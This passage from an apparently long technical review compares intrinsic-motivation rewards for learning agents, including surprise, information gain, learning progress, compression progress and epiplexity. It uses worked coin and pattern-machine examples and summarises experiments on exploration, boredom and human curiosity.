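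In the world with STAY and FLIP, the best agent keeps returning to both states, so one long run has the same frequencies as the average over many runs. The difficulty arises in worlds where an agent can stay in one part and never cross into the others. A designer can avoid it by computing P(x′) from the agent's own past.

### What the agent has to know already

Most of the derivation assumes that the agent knows P(z|h,a), the probabilities of what its actions will lead to. If it has to estimate them from a short history, it will tend to overestimate its predictive power. Suppose an agent at the coin machine has two buttons that do nothing, and presses each once. Half the time, the display shows different symbols after the two presses, and the agent estimates its predictive power at 1 bit, as if the buttons determined the display. The other half of the time, the estimate is zero. The average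 estimate is therefore half a bit, although the true value is zero.

Still suggests correcting the estimate for sample size, and starting with high values of λ and μ and lowering them as data accumulate. The agent would first learn a coarse model and add detail once it had enough evidence. Earlier work had given a lower limit for λ, below which the model starts to fit noise in the data, but the corresponding limit for μ remained to be worked out. Santos and colleagues report that, for fully observed worlds, later researchers have extended general methods for convex objectives to cases where the dynamics are unknown.

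A larger difficulty is that the objective doesn't reward the agent for acquiring this knowledge. Still and Precup argue that staying in state 0 forever would be bad for learning, but the agent in their calculation already knows every transition probability and leaves state 0 because leaving makes its experience more varied. Little and Sommer (2013), in *Learning and exploration in action-perception loops*, conclude that predictive information doesn't drive fast learning on its own and is more suitable once the agent has a good model. They propose, but did not test, adding it to a reward for expected improvements in the model, so that the agent would first investigate and later play, as children often do with a new object.

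Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, give an example in which an agent must choose between varied experience and evidence about the world. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the display. Play keeps the display responding to the agent's buttons, by a rule the agent already knows, but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. They proved that agents maximising discounted surprise or empowerment always choose play. They didn't analyse predictive power, but it would also favour play, since in the long run play yields about 1 bit per step and inspection yields none.

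### A later test in two games

Neither original paper contains an experiment. Still gives only the theory, and Still and Precup add the two worked examples and leave larger tests to future work. Sledge, Emigh and Príncipe (2018), in *Guided Policy Exploration for Markov Decision Processes*, later tested a very similar rule, with an information term for the next state, a weighted task value and a limit on policy complexity.

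One test used a simplified version of the arcade game *Centipede*, in which the player moves sideways and shoots at a centipede coming down the screen. The agent knew only its own position and that of the nearest enemy. When the weight on the task was a tenth of its standard value or less, the agent scored badly, often moving to a neighbouring cell when it could have attacked and firing when no enemy was near. Scores improved as the weight rose to about its standard value, but raising it further didn't help. An established method that explores each state a set number of times before exploiting it needed twice as many games to reach the same scores. In the second game, *Crossy Road*, the new rule also did much better than two common methods of random exploration.

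These results show that a rule of this form can work in a game, but they are weaker evidence about predictive power itself. The limit on complexity also made the agent treat similar situations alike, which would speed up learning regardless of what it was exploring for. Sledge and colleagues also describe the information term as drawing the agent to places where its model is poor until the model improves. That would make the term a reward for learning, unlike predictive power.

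## Rewarding what can be learned

An agent rewarded for predictive power can keep earning reward from a pattern it learned long ago. Several methods instead reward changes in what the agent knows, and they can give quite different rewards for the same observation.

### Three measures of learning

Information gain requires a list of hypotheses θ about the world, each with a probability. The reward is the fall in the entropy of these probabilities when the agent takes action a and observes o:

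information gain = H(θ | h) − H(θ | h, a, o)

Here h is the history so far, and θ could be the pattern on a machine, the bias of a coin or the map of a maze. An agent choosing its next action doesn't yet know o, so it uses the expected gain, which is the mutual information I(o; θ | h, a). *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) writes the reward in this form for a series of future observations.

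Learning progress doesn't need a list of hypotheses. It compares the agent's predictions before and after it learns from an observation:

learning progress = log₂ P_new(o) − log₂ P_old(o)

If learning raises the probability that the model gives to o from ¼ to ½, the agent earns 1 bit.

Compression progress applies the same idea to the agent's entire history:

compression progress = L_old(h) − L_new(h)

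L(h) is the number of bits needed to write down the model and everything in the history that the model doesn't predict. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) stresses that the old and new models must be tested on the same history. Otherwise an agent could appear to have learned just by moving from a noisy place to a quiet one.

The model's length has to count because a model can memorise. Suppose an agent stores 100 flips of the coin machine and then predicts those same flips perfectly. If we ignored the model's length, this would look like 100 bits of progress. But the stored flips add 100 bits to the model, so the total description is no shorter. Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, recommends including the model's length for this reason.

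Compression progress can also differ from the other two measures when the agent does learn. At the pattern machine, an agent that knows the rules gets 1 bit of information gain and 1 bit of learning progress from the first symbol. Its compression progress is zero, because the bit it no longer needs for the history is now part of the model. Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know the machine repeats, stores 30 symbols at 1 bit each, and then notices that they repeat every three steps. If the instruction to repeat takes 10 bits, the description shrinks from 30 bits to 13, and the agent gets 17 bits of compression progress without seeing anything new.

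Schmidhuber's design allows for such late discoveries. The compressor runs separately from the program that chooses actions, and it can do some of its work while the agent "sleeps". But a reward may arrive long after the actions that produced the data, so the agent has trouble working out which actions to repeat. Testing a model on the whole history also takes longer as the history grows, and the practical versions that Schmidhuber reviews looked at only part of it.

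### Red boxes and blue boxes

Once an agent has learned all it can from something, it earns no more reward there. Schmidhuber uses an example to show that such a reward can still teach the agent where to go next, even though the places that gave reward in the past have the least left to learn. In his example, each red box holds a new geometric pattern that the agent can easily learn, and each blue box holds white noise. Opening the same red box repeatedly soon earns nothing, but the agent can learn the policy of opening the next unopened red box.

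An agent rewarded for surprise would get more reward by sitting in front of a blue box, and a count bonus would send the agent to both colours equally. The example depends on the colour reliably indicating what is inside. If the boxes all looked the same, the agent would have to open each one and watch for a while to tell whether it was making progress.

### Why known noise gives no information gain

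Orseau and colleagues built their 2013 agent on information gain, and it ignores noise because of the way Bayes' rule changes the weights of its hypotheses. If hypothesis ν gave the observation o a probability of ν(o), and the weighted average over all hypotheses was ξ(o), then

new weight = old weight × ν(o) / ξ(o)

The agent gains information only when its hypotheses disagree about what will happen. At the coin machine, every hypothesis gives each symbol a probability of ½, so ξ(o) is also ½ and the ratio is 1. The weights therefore stay the same whichever symbol appears, and the gain is zero. At the pattern machine, four of the eight hypotheses predict a 1 with certainty and the other four predict a 0. After a 1, the first group's weights double and the second group's fall to zero, which reduces the entropy from 3 bits to 2.

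The pattern machine therefore gives 1 bit on each of the first three steps and nothing afterwards. The other three never give anything, because the agent already knows everything about them. With a discount factor below 1, the best policy is to go to the pattern machine at once and stay for three symbols. After that, all four machines are equally good, which is a separate problem.

An agent's total information gain can't on average exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs. An agent with eight equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 3 bits of information over its whole life. Flipping more coins at every step would raise the reward for surprise without limit, but not the total information gain.

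A single observation can increase the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a coin favours 0 by nine to one, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it favours 1 by nine to one. If the coin shows 1, the two hypotheses become equally likely and the entropy rises from 0.469 bits to 1. If the reward is the fall in entropy, the agent receives −0.531, although it has learned something important. The divergence D(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs) avoids this problem because it is never negative, and here it gives a reward of 0.737 bits. The two rewards have the same expected value, 0.211 bits. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use the fall in entropy, while *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* uses the divergence.

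Orseau and colleagues also show that their agent avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. This is probably because a trapped agent can't learn about anything outside the trap, so it loses all the reward it could have earned there. An agent rewarded for surprise has no such reason to avoid a trap that is noisy enough.

An agent with a task can also use information gain to decide when to explore. The BayesExp algorithm pursues the task reward until the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls over time, and then spends a while seeking information. According to Aslanides and colleagues, this is enough to guarantee that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy tends to zero. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a very broad set of hypotheses, has no such guarantee because it may explore too little.

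### A coin with an unknown bias

So far the agent has known that the coin is fair. Suppose instead that the machine shows 1 with a fixed probability θ. The agent doesn't know θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Before the first flip, the agent gives each symbol a probability of ½, so its uncertainty about the flip is 1 bit. Someone who knew θ would be less uncertain. The average of that person's uncertainty over all possible values of θ is

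∫₀¹ H(θ) dθ = 1/(2 ln 2) = 0.721 bits

where H(θ) is the entropy of a coin with bias θ. The expected information gain about the bias is the difference, 1 − 0.721 = 0.279 bits.

The best forecast of the probability of a 1 is (number of 1s + 1)/(number of flips + 2), the same rule that the agents in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration* use for worlds with a uniform prior. If the first flip is a 1, the forecast for the second is ⅔. The uncertainty about the second flip is then 0.918 bits, of which 0.721 is noise on average, leaving 0.197 bits that can be learned. This amount falls to 0.153 bits for the third flip, 0.060 for the tenth and 0.007 for the hundredth.

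Noise is therefore worth watching for a while if the agent doesn't yet know how it behaves. The total reward grows at the logarithmic rate that Bialek and colleagues found for one unknown parameter and reaches about 2.7 bits after 100 flips. An agent rewarded for surprise would receive about 75 bits from the same flips.

The other measures give different values for the first flip. In the table, each improvement in later forecasts is measured in bits and averaged over the coin's possible outcomes.

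| Reward for the first flip | Unknown bias | Coin known to be fair |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 | 1 |
| Learning progress, tested on the same flip | 0.415 | 0 |
| Information gain about the bias | 0.279 | 0 |
| Improvement in forecasts of the next 99 flips | 0.272 | 0 |
| Improvement in forecasts of the next 9 flips | 0.218 | 0 |
| Improvement in the forecast of the next flip | 0.082 | 0 |

Learning progress is higher than information gain because it uses the same flip twice, once to change the forecast and once to test it. Seeing a 1 raises the predicted probability of a 1 from ½ to ⅔, so learning progress is log₂(⅔ ÷ ½) = 0.415. Testing on later flips gives a lower value because predicting a short run of flips uses only part of what the agent has learned about the bias.

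The last row shows the quantity Little and Sommer used in their exploration experiments. They call the extra surprise from an imperfect model "missing information", and reward an action by how much it is expected to reduce this surprise. For this coin, the missing information is 0.279 bits before the first flip and 0.197 after it, so the reward is 0.082. The agent learns 0.279 bits about the bias from the flip, but its next forecast improves by less than a third of that. The term "information gain" is therefore ambiguous unless the designer specifies what the information is about.

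### Patterns that a learner can't find

These calculations assume an agent that can work out every consequence of its hypotheses. Real agents can't, and they may fail to find a pattern in what they observe. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can compute them all, but a simple statistical learner that looks at a limited number of recent digits can't predict the next one better than chance.

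A pseudorandom generator, an even harder case, is a short program that turns a seed, a secret string of random bits, into a much longer stream that looks random. Suppose a machine displays such a stream, made from a seed of 128 bits, and the agent knows the program but not the seed. With unlimited computing power, the agent could test every possible seed against what it had seen. It would learn about 1 bit from each symbol until it had identified the seed, then predict the rest perfectly, for a total of 128 bits of information gain. A real agent can't try 2¹²⁸ seeds. If the generator is secure, no efficient method predicts the next symbol noticeably better than guessing, so for the agent the stream is effectively the same as a series of coin flips. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist, but much of cryptography relies on them.

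Entropy and mutual information can't express this difference, because they take no account of the effort needed to make a prediction. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define two quantities that do. Let X be the data, and consider only programs P that can give a probability to any possible data within a time limit T. The best program is the one that minimises

|P| + E[ log₂ 1/P(X) ]

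where |P| is the length of the program in bits. For this best program, |P| is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with time T can extract. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to this observer. Together they are the same kind of two-part description that compression progress tries to shorten.

Flips of a fair coin have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a very short program can give each outcome a probability of ½. A constant display has little of either. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any observer limited to efficient methods, the output of a secure pseudorandom generator has nearly the maximum time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. The definition averages over all the seeds that might have been used, so a short, fast program that contains one seed predicts the output from that seed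 perfectly but fails on nearly all the others.

They also tested the idea on cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly, so there was little structure and little apparent randomness. Under rule 30, they made no progress. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly with more training, which indicates high epiplexity. All three rules are deterministic and about equally simple to write down, so neither the length of a rule nor the absence of noise shows how much a model will learn from it.

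How much a model can learn from data also depends on what it has to predict. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games that listed the moves and then the final position, and on the same games with the position first. Inferring the moves from the position is harder than working out the position from the moves. The models trained on the harder order had higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, except when they had little computing power. This suggests that two agents could see the same events but receive different rewards for learning, because their world models predict the events in a different order.

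Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from a neural network's training:

epiplexity ≈ Σ (loss at step i − final loss)

The loss measures how improbable each new piece of data was under the network's predictions, and the sum is the area between the learning curve and its final level. This area is small if the loss never falls or immediately falls to its final level, and large if the network keeps improving for a long time. For an ideal learner, it equals the predictive information that Bialek and colleagues calculated. The estimate is a heuristic. A more rigorous method typically takes two to ten times as long and usually gives values several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank data sets in a similar order.

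Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity for choosing training data and don't use it to reward an agent. It measures how much structure a model absorbs, whether or not that structure is useful for a given task. But their results support basing the reward on the agent's own learning curve, because the boundary between structure and noise depends on the learner. With more computing power, epiplexity usually rises and time-bounded entropy falls, so a larger agent might learn a great deal from a stream that a smaller one learns nothing from.

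### Estimating progress with neural networks

A neural network that predicts images has no list of weighted hypotheses, and calculating its information gain usually takes too much computation. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of learning that are easier to compute. In the 1991 system that Schmidhuber describes, a second network learned to predict how much the world model would change. Noise gave the world model very different targets from step to step, but the second network could learn that noise had little lasting effect on the model.

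Another approach, from 2019, trains several world models on the same data and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions. The models start from different random settings, so their predictions tend to differ on things they haven't yet learned. With enough experience of static, they should all predict the same average grey, and the reward should disappear. Until then, noise can still attract the agent, and the method requires training several models instead of one.

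*Learning Progress Monitoring*, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, uses two networks. One is the world model, which predicts the next observation. The other is an error model, which predicts how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been. The method works as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the program computes ε, the logarithm of the world model's mean squared error on the new observation.
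2. It stores the old observation, the action and the error in a queue of fixed length.
3. After every N steps, it updates the world model on the stored experience. It also trains the error model on the queue, which holds errors made before the update.
4. At each step, the agent earns the predicted old error minus the actual current one:

r = g(o, a) − ε

where g is the error model. Until the queue is full, the reward is zero.

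When the agent watches static, the world model soon stops improving. Its current error then varies around the value that the error model predicts, so the reward averages zero. If a transition is learnable, each update brings the current error below the old one, and the agent earns a positive reward until there is nothing left to learn. The world model is tested on an observation it hasn't yet trained on, so the agent can't earn a reward when the model memorises noise.

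Because of the logarithm, halving the error earns the same reward however large the error was. The method can therefore undervalue a small pattern in a noisy picture. If noise contributes an error of 1 and the pattern contributes 0.01, learning the pattern completely lowers the log error by only 0.01. Without the noise, the same improvement would earn a very large reward.

Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the reward is at least a constant times the information gain about the world model's parameters, and that one is zero exactly when the other is. A lower bound doesn't guarantee that a larger reward means a larger gain, though they call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain. The proof assumes that the model's fit depends only on the logarithm of its mean squared error. It also assumes independent Gaussian noise, and the researchers say it is difficult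 to analyse what happens without that assumption.

### What the experiments found

The simplest test used images of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same image, while a 1 was followed by a randomly chosen image of a digit from 2 to 9. The new method's reward fell to zero in both cases after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts estimated noise from the prediction error took about 400 steps, and for a while it gave more reward for the random images. A third method, EDT, which rewards an agent for being far from the states it has seen in the current episode, continued to give more reward for the random images.

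The researchers then put agents in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. In one version, a wall showed random pixels. In another, the agent's view changed to a random photograph when it stood still. Agents using the new method visited the most places in both, averaging 1,434 and 1,340 over ten runs. The researchers write that the new method led in every version, but in their figures EDT led in the version without noise, by 1,276 to about 1,269. Oddly, the new method also covered more of the maze with noise than without, which the researchers don't explain.

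Another test used a simulated car in a valley. The researchers divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many an agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent could choose an extra action that froze the car and showed random numbers. These are some of the results, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
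| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Distance from earlier states (EDT) | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Random network distillation | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 |
| Prediction error on features that identify the action | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Noise affected the new method least, but several other methods explored more without noise. The new method's lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results had a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

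In three Atari games, each played with and without noise, the new method scored highest in four of the six cases. Noise lowered its score by less than 5% in two games and didn't hurt it in the third. It also began scoring in *Montezuma's Revenge* within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed at least 40 million. In that game, the intrinsic reward declined as the agent got used to the rooms, then jumped when it entered a new region. The agents also received the games' points as rewards, so the scores don't show how well the intrinsic reward would work alone.

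### Measuring progress without retraining

All these methods have to update a network before they can measure whether it has improved. A sequence model, the kind of network behind chatbots, can often adapt without an update. If it has trained on histories from many worlds, it can use a history from a new world to adjust its predictions there. This is called in-context learning. To measure how much an observation helped, one can hide it from the model and see how much worse the predictions become.

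Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, investigated when this gives the right answer. They proposed adding up the improvement in the predictions of all later observations in a trial, which corresponds to the lower rows of the table for the unknown coin. They also tried testing learning progress on the same observation. They showed the model the result of an action, then prompted it as if the action were being repeated and read off the probability it now gave to the same result.

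Their positive result covers experiments in which each outcome depends only on the chosen action and some hidden fact, as with the unknown coin. Here, on average, the new reward is never more than the information gain, and learning progress is never less than it. The new reward gets closer to the information gain as the trial gets longer, as the table shows. Learning progress gets closer only as the agent runs out of things to learn, when learning progress and information gain are both near zero anyway.

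The new reward can fail if one observation directly affects the next. Suppose a display keeps its current symbol three times out of four and otherwise changes it. If the agent already knows this rule, the information gain is zero. But seeing the current symbol still helps the agent predict the next one. Its uncertainty about the next symbol is 0.811 bits when it predicts from the current symbol, and 0.954 bits when it predicts from the symbol before that. The agent therefore receives a reward of 0.143 bits for each symbol except the last one in the trial, although it learns nothing about how the display works.

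Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward computed from a finite number of the model's predictions equals the information gain in every world of this kind. For any such reward, they construct two worlds that give the same average reward even though the agent has more to learn in one than in the other. The direct effect usually fades with time, so using only predictions far in the future would remove it. But the agent would need extremely long trials, and the model would have to predict across long gaps, which current sequence models do poorly. The problem affects most settings where an agent moves around, because what it sees next depends on where it is now.

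Their experiments cover only the easier kind of world. In one experiment, the agent had to learn an unknown function by measuring it at chosen points, some much noisier than others. An agent rewarded for surprise chose the noisy points and learned less about the function than an agent that measured at random. Agents trained on either of the other two rewards did as well as agents rewarded directly for learning the function.

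The other tests were the code-breaking game *Mastermind* and a game in which potions transform stones according to hidden rules. Without noise, surprise worked about as well as the other rewards. The researchers then added a colour that corrupted the feedback in *Mastermind*, and a type of stone in the potion game that always turned into a random one. The agent rewarded for surprise did worse than random play in both games, while the agents rewarded for learning still did well.

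In each case, the researchers had first trained the sequence model on many worlds of the same kind, using random actions. A trained agent chooses more informative actions, which produce unfamiliar histories on which the model may predict less well. The model can also use only a limited amount of history, and its predictions tend to improve more slowly as the history gets longer, so an agent that runs for a long time would probably need to retrain it occasionally. Large general-purpose models may not be a good substitute, because Elmoznino and colleagues' theory assumes the predictions of an ideal Bayesian learner, and they warn that these models' predictions often differ from that ideal.

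## Boredom: when nothing more can be learned

Boredom, as a property of a reward, means that the reward from a source falls once the agent has stopped learning from it. An agent can be bored in this sense whether or not it feels anything.

In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, Schmidhuber (1991) explains that his earlier reward for prediction error already produced a kind of boredom, because the reward fell as the world model improved. The reward didn't fall when the input was noise, however, so he changed it to make the agent lose interest both in what it had already learned and in what it couldn't learn.

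In the new design, a second module estimates how large the world model's error will be in each situation. After every observation the program updates both, and the agent earns the fall in expected error:

r = expected error before the update − expected error after it

The expected error settles at zero on the constant machine and at one wrong guess in two on the coin machine. The reward stops in both cases. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, compares this with babies and scientists, who lose interest in what they can predict and in what they expect to remain unpredictable despite some effort.

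The 1991 test used a 100-state world that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The world model's error on the fixed responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, though the paper gives no average.

### Three kinds of stagnation

Boredom helps an agent if it makes the agent move at the right time to a place where it can learn more. This can fail in three ways, and different rewards cause each failure.

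| What happens | Rewards that produce it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays with a mastered source because it still pays | Surprise, low surprise, empowerment, predictive power | The coin, constant, button and known pattern machines, respectively |
| The agent leaves a source too early because progress has paused | Learning progress and compression progress, if the agent judges by recent results | A repeating pattern that the agent hasn't noticed yet |
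| No learnable source is left | Information gain, learning progress, compression progress | All four machines after the third symbol of the pattern |

Staying with a source it has already mastered is a fault in an agent only if the designer wanted it to learn. An agent can also stop learning while it keeps moving around. If its reward is state entropy, it keeps visiting the states it can reach long after it has learned everything about them.

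An agent may leave a source too early when the reward for learning comes late. The agent that doesn't know the pattern machine repeats needs 13 bits to describe the sequence as a repeating pattern, so it can't make compression progress until it has stored 14 symbols at 1 bit each. If it gives up on any source after ten symbols without progress, it will never discover the pattern.

It can make sense for an agent to leave a source before learning everything it can from it, because it may learn faster elsewhere. Under the marginal value theorem from foraging research, an animal should leave a patch of food when its rate of gain there falls to the average rate it can achieve overall, counting travel time. *Information-Seeking, Learning and the Marginal Value Theorem* applies similar reasoning to knowledge.

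The rule applies to the coin with an unknown bias, from which the agent learns less with every flip. Suppose the agent has an endless supply of these coins and flips each one the same number of times. It learns fastest by leaving each coin after two flips if moving to a new one takes one step, and after nine flips if moving takes ten steps.

When no learnable source is left, every option has the same value, and the agent's behaviour depends on how the program breaks ties. The information-gain agent in Aslanides's grid moved at random once it had found the dispenser. This does little harm in a fixed world. But if the world can change, an agent that has settled in one corner will miss whatever appears elsewhere. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason for judging agents on how evenly they keep visiting all states, as well as on what they discover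 and how accurate their models become. In its simulations, with few exceptions, information gain was the best reward for discovery and accuracy, and novelty was the best for visiting states evenly.

Rewarding learning progress also causes problems when the world changes. Suppose the pattern machine switches to a new pattern after the agent has mastered the old one. The agent's predictions get worse, so its measured progress is negative, and the reward drives it away just when it has something new to learn. *Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) proposes rewarding the size of the change, whether predictions get better or worse.

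This would keep the agent at the machine, but it could also reward luck. If the agent measured progress by comparing its share of correct guesses in the first seven of 15 trials with its share in the last eight, the two shares would differ by 21 percentage points on average on the coin machine. The positive and negative differences cancel out over time, but their absolute values do not. The agent would need longer averages to tell real change from chance, which would make it slower to notice real change.

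### Why a fading reward is hard to optimise

Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that an action taken in a given state always has the same expected reward. A reward that fades as the agent learns breaks this assumption. Including the agent's knowledge in the state restores it. This takes only a record of the first three symbols if the agent knows the rules of the pattern machine, but it would take every weight in the network if the agent uses a neural network.

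Otherwise the agent has to rely on past rewards, which are out of date. Suppose it keeps a running estimate of the reward from each machine, and moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward. After the three symbols of the pattern, the estimate has risen from zero to 0.271 bits. It then takes 32 steps without reward to fall below 0.01, so the agent may stay ten times as long after mastering the pattern as it took to learn it. If the estimate moves halfway each time, seven steps are enough, but the agent will also leave a source from which it could still learn a lot if the rewards pause briefly.

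Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Position*, add two practical difficulties. Measuring how much an agent learns from a task may require a whole training run, so collecting examples of progress takes a lot of compute. And when a model trains on a large batch of data, it is hard to tell which items improved it. They conclude that the usual measures of learning are mostly retrospective. An agent has to decide where to direct its effort before it knows the result, so it has to use past progress to estimate future progress.

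### Does recent progress mean there is more to come?

Herrmann and Schmidhuber treat anything an agent might learn from as a string of bits. With more computing time, the agent may find a shorter description of the string, but the description can stay the same length for a long time and then suddenly get shorter. They ask whether an agent that has just found a shorter description should expect to find another.

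The answer depends on which strings are likely to occur, and three priors make different assumptions about this. Under the length prior, a string's probability depends only on its length, as if someone had typed it at random. Under the algorithmic prior, the string is the output of a randomly typed program, so strings with short programs are more likely. The speed prior also penalises programs that take a long time to run.

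Let g measure the effort since the last discovery. More precisely, g is the complexity in bits up to which the agent has searched for models, minus the complexity of the model that gave the last improvement. Under the length prior, the expected further saving is about

2^(−(g−1)) bits

This is 1 bit when g is 1, 0.06 bits when g is 5 and 0.002 bits when g is 10. Under the algorithmic prior, the expected improvement falls somewhat more slowly and is greater when more of the string is unexplained. Under the speed prior, an agent that has already searched far enough should expect no further improvement, because it would already have found any description that is quick to compute.

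Recent progress can therefore justify more effort, but the expectation of more progress falls exponentially as effort passes without any. A lack of progress never proves that nothing more can be learned, because strings with very late discoveries exist, though they are rare under these priors. The effort scale also differs greatly from ordinary time. Searching up to a complexity of k bits corresponds to the longest time any k-bit program can run before halting, which grows faster than any computable function of k. The formulas support a general rule of thumb, but a real agent can't use them to calculate how many steps to wait.

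A simpler example shows how much the assumed distribution matters. Suppose half of all machines are coins and half repeat a pattern of unknown length. In one world, long patterns are very rare, and only 1/2ⁿ of patterns are longer than n symbols. In another, they are fairly common, and 1/(n + 1) of patterns are longer than n symbols. An agent watches 11 symbols, which rule out every pattern of up to ten symbols. In the first world, the chance that the machine has a pattern is now about 0.1%, and the agent should leave. In the second, the chance is still 8%, and it is still 1% after 101 symbols have ruled out every pattern of up to 100.

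One objection is that an agent should decide when to stop studying something by looking at what it is, instead of at its own learning curve. It should spend longer on a mathematical proof than on a recording of static, even if it has made the same progress on both. Herrmann and Schmidhuber reply that recognising the kind of object amounts to choosing a more specific prior. That seems right, but it also means the curve alone is a weak guide for an agent that knows something about its world.

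They then suggest that past progress would be a reliable sign that more can be learned only in a world with structure at many scales, where each discovery opens up new puzzles, as seems to happen with weather, living things and fractals such as the Mandelbrot set. In such a world, a long history of steady discoveries should count for more than the date of the last one. Nobody has yet formally defined a prior that favours objects of this kind.

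The paper therefore warns that synthetic data, the text and tasks that AI developers generate with models to train other models, may lack the depth of natural objects. A model could then make some progress at first and find nothing more to learn, and a filter that selects data for early progress would pick exactly this material. Learning would slow down even though the filter kept rating the data as interesting. The warning applies only if synthetic data does lack this depth, and the paper has no experiment showing how often that happens.

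### Do people get bored in the same way?

By the mid-twentieth century, psychologists were proposing that people prefer a moderate level of novelty. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) traces the idea through work by Dember and Earl, Berlyne, and Hunt. A reward for learning should produce this preference, since an organism learns little from very easy or very hard material. But the organism could also simply like moderate surprise.

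In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) tested seven- and eight-month-old infants. In the first experiment, 42 infants watched a box on a screen open repeatedly, with or without a toy inside. The probability that the toy appeared ranged from 0 to 1 across sequences, and each sequence ended when the infant looked away for a second. The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer who had counted the earlier ones.

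Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising, and least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, a probability of 42%. A second experiment, with 30 infants and three boxes, gave the same U-shaped curve. The effect was small and barely significant in the first experiment (p = 0.049), and considerably larger in the second.

These results count against the idea that infants simply seek the most or the least surprise, but they don't show that infants follow learning progress. A toy that appears half the time gives about 1 bit of surprise per event, close to the infants' favourite level, and it still does so after an observer has learned nearly everything about its probability. To tell whether infants prefer moderate surprise or learning progress, one would have to measure how much they were still learning.

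*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) came closer to doing this. In an online game, 382 adults guessed which of two foods a monster would eat, and learned at once whether they were right. Three of the four monster families had rules of increasing difficulty, while the fourth family's preferences were random. After 15 compulsory trials with each family, people made 250 free choices. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as possible for a test, and the other 186 to play as they liked.

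Both groups showed signs of stagnation. An even split would have put 25% of their time into each family, but people preparing for the test spent 37% on the random family, and people without a test spent 33% on the easiest one. Still, 52 people in the group without a test mastered all three learnable families, compared with 88 in the test group.

To explain the choices, the researchers gave each family a value at each moment:

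value = w₁ × percent correct + w₂ × learning progress

Percent correct covered the last 15 guesses in that family, and learning progress was the difference between the earlier and later parts of those 15. For over 70% of the people in each group, a model with both terms predicted choices better than a model with either term alone. This is evidence that people respond to changes in their performance as well as its level, even without instructions to learn. Learning progress still mattered when the researchers added a term for familiarity, which makes it less likely that the pattern arose only because people kept choosing the same family and improved there.

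Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three rules, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought out low scores. The researchers did not assign people to these strategies, so part of the difference may arise because people who are good at learning the hardest rule make progress on it and therefore have a reason to stay. The models also did not include closely related rewards such as information gain, so the study can't distinguish these from learning progress.

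People may use different rules to decide when to leave an environment and where to go next. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer in an environment while they were making more progress there. Their choice of the next environment depended on how much progress they expected and how new it looked. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (2024), 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game also preferred activities that were newer and offered more progress.

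In *Experienced entropy drives choice behavior in a boring decision-making task*, Seiler, Dan and colleagues (2022) set out to bore people by asking them to choose between two buttons 300 times for no reward. In the main comparison, one button always showed the same picture, and the other showed a random picture from a set of 449. A version with spoken words worked the same way. Within a few dozen trials, people chose the varied button about 80% of the time. On average, they rated their boredom at 35% before the task and 91% after it.

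In a further experiment, 148 people chose between picture sets of many different sizes. The entropy of the pictures each person had seen from each button predicted their next choice better than the ratio of the set sizes did. This shows that people avoid monotony, but it can't show that they wanted to learn. The pictures came in random order, so the choice was close to choosing between the constant machine and a random draw from 449 outcomes, and an agent rewarded for surprise would make the same choice. The high boredom ratings at the end also suggest that random variety did little to relieve boredom, although the repetitive clicking may have caused those ratings.

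### A model in which boredom drives the agent on

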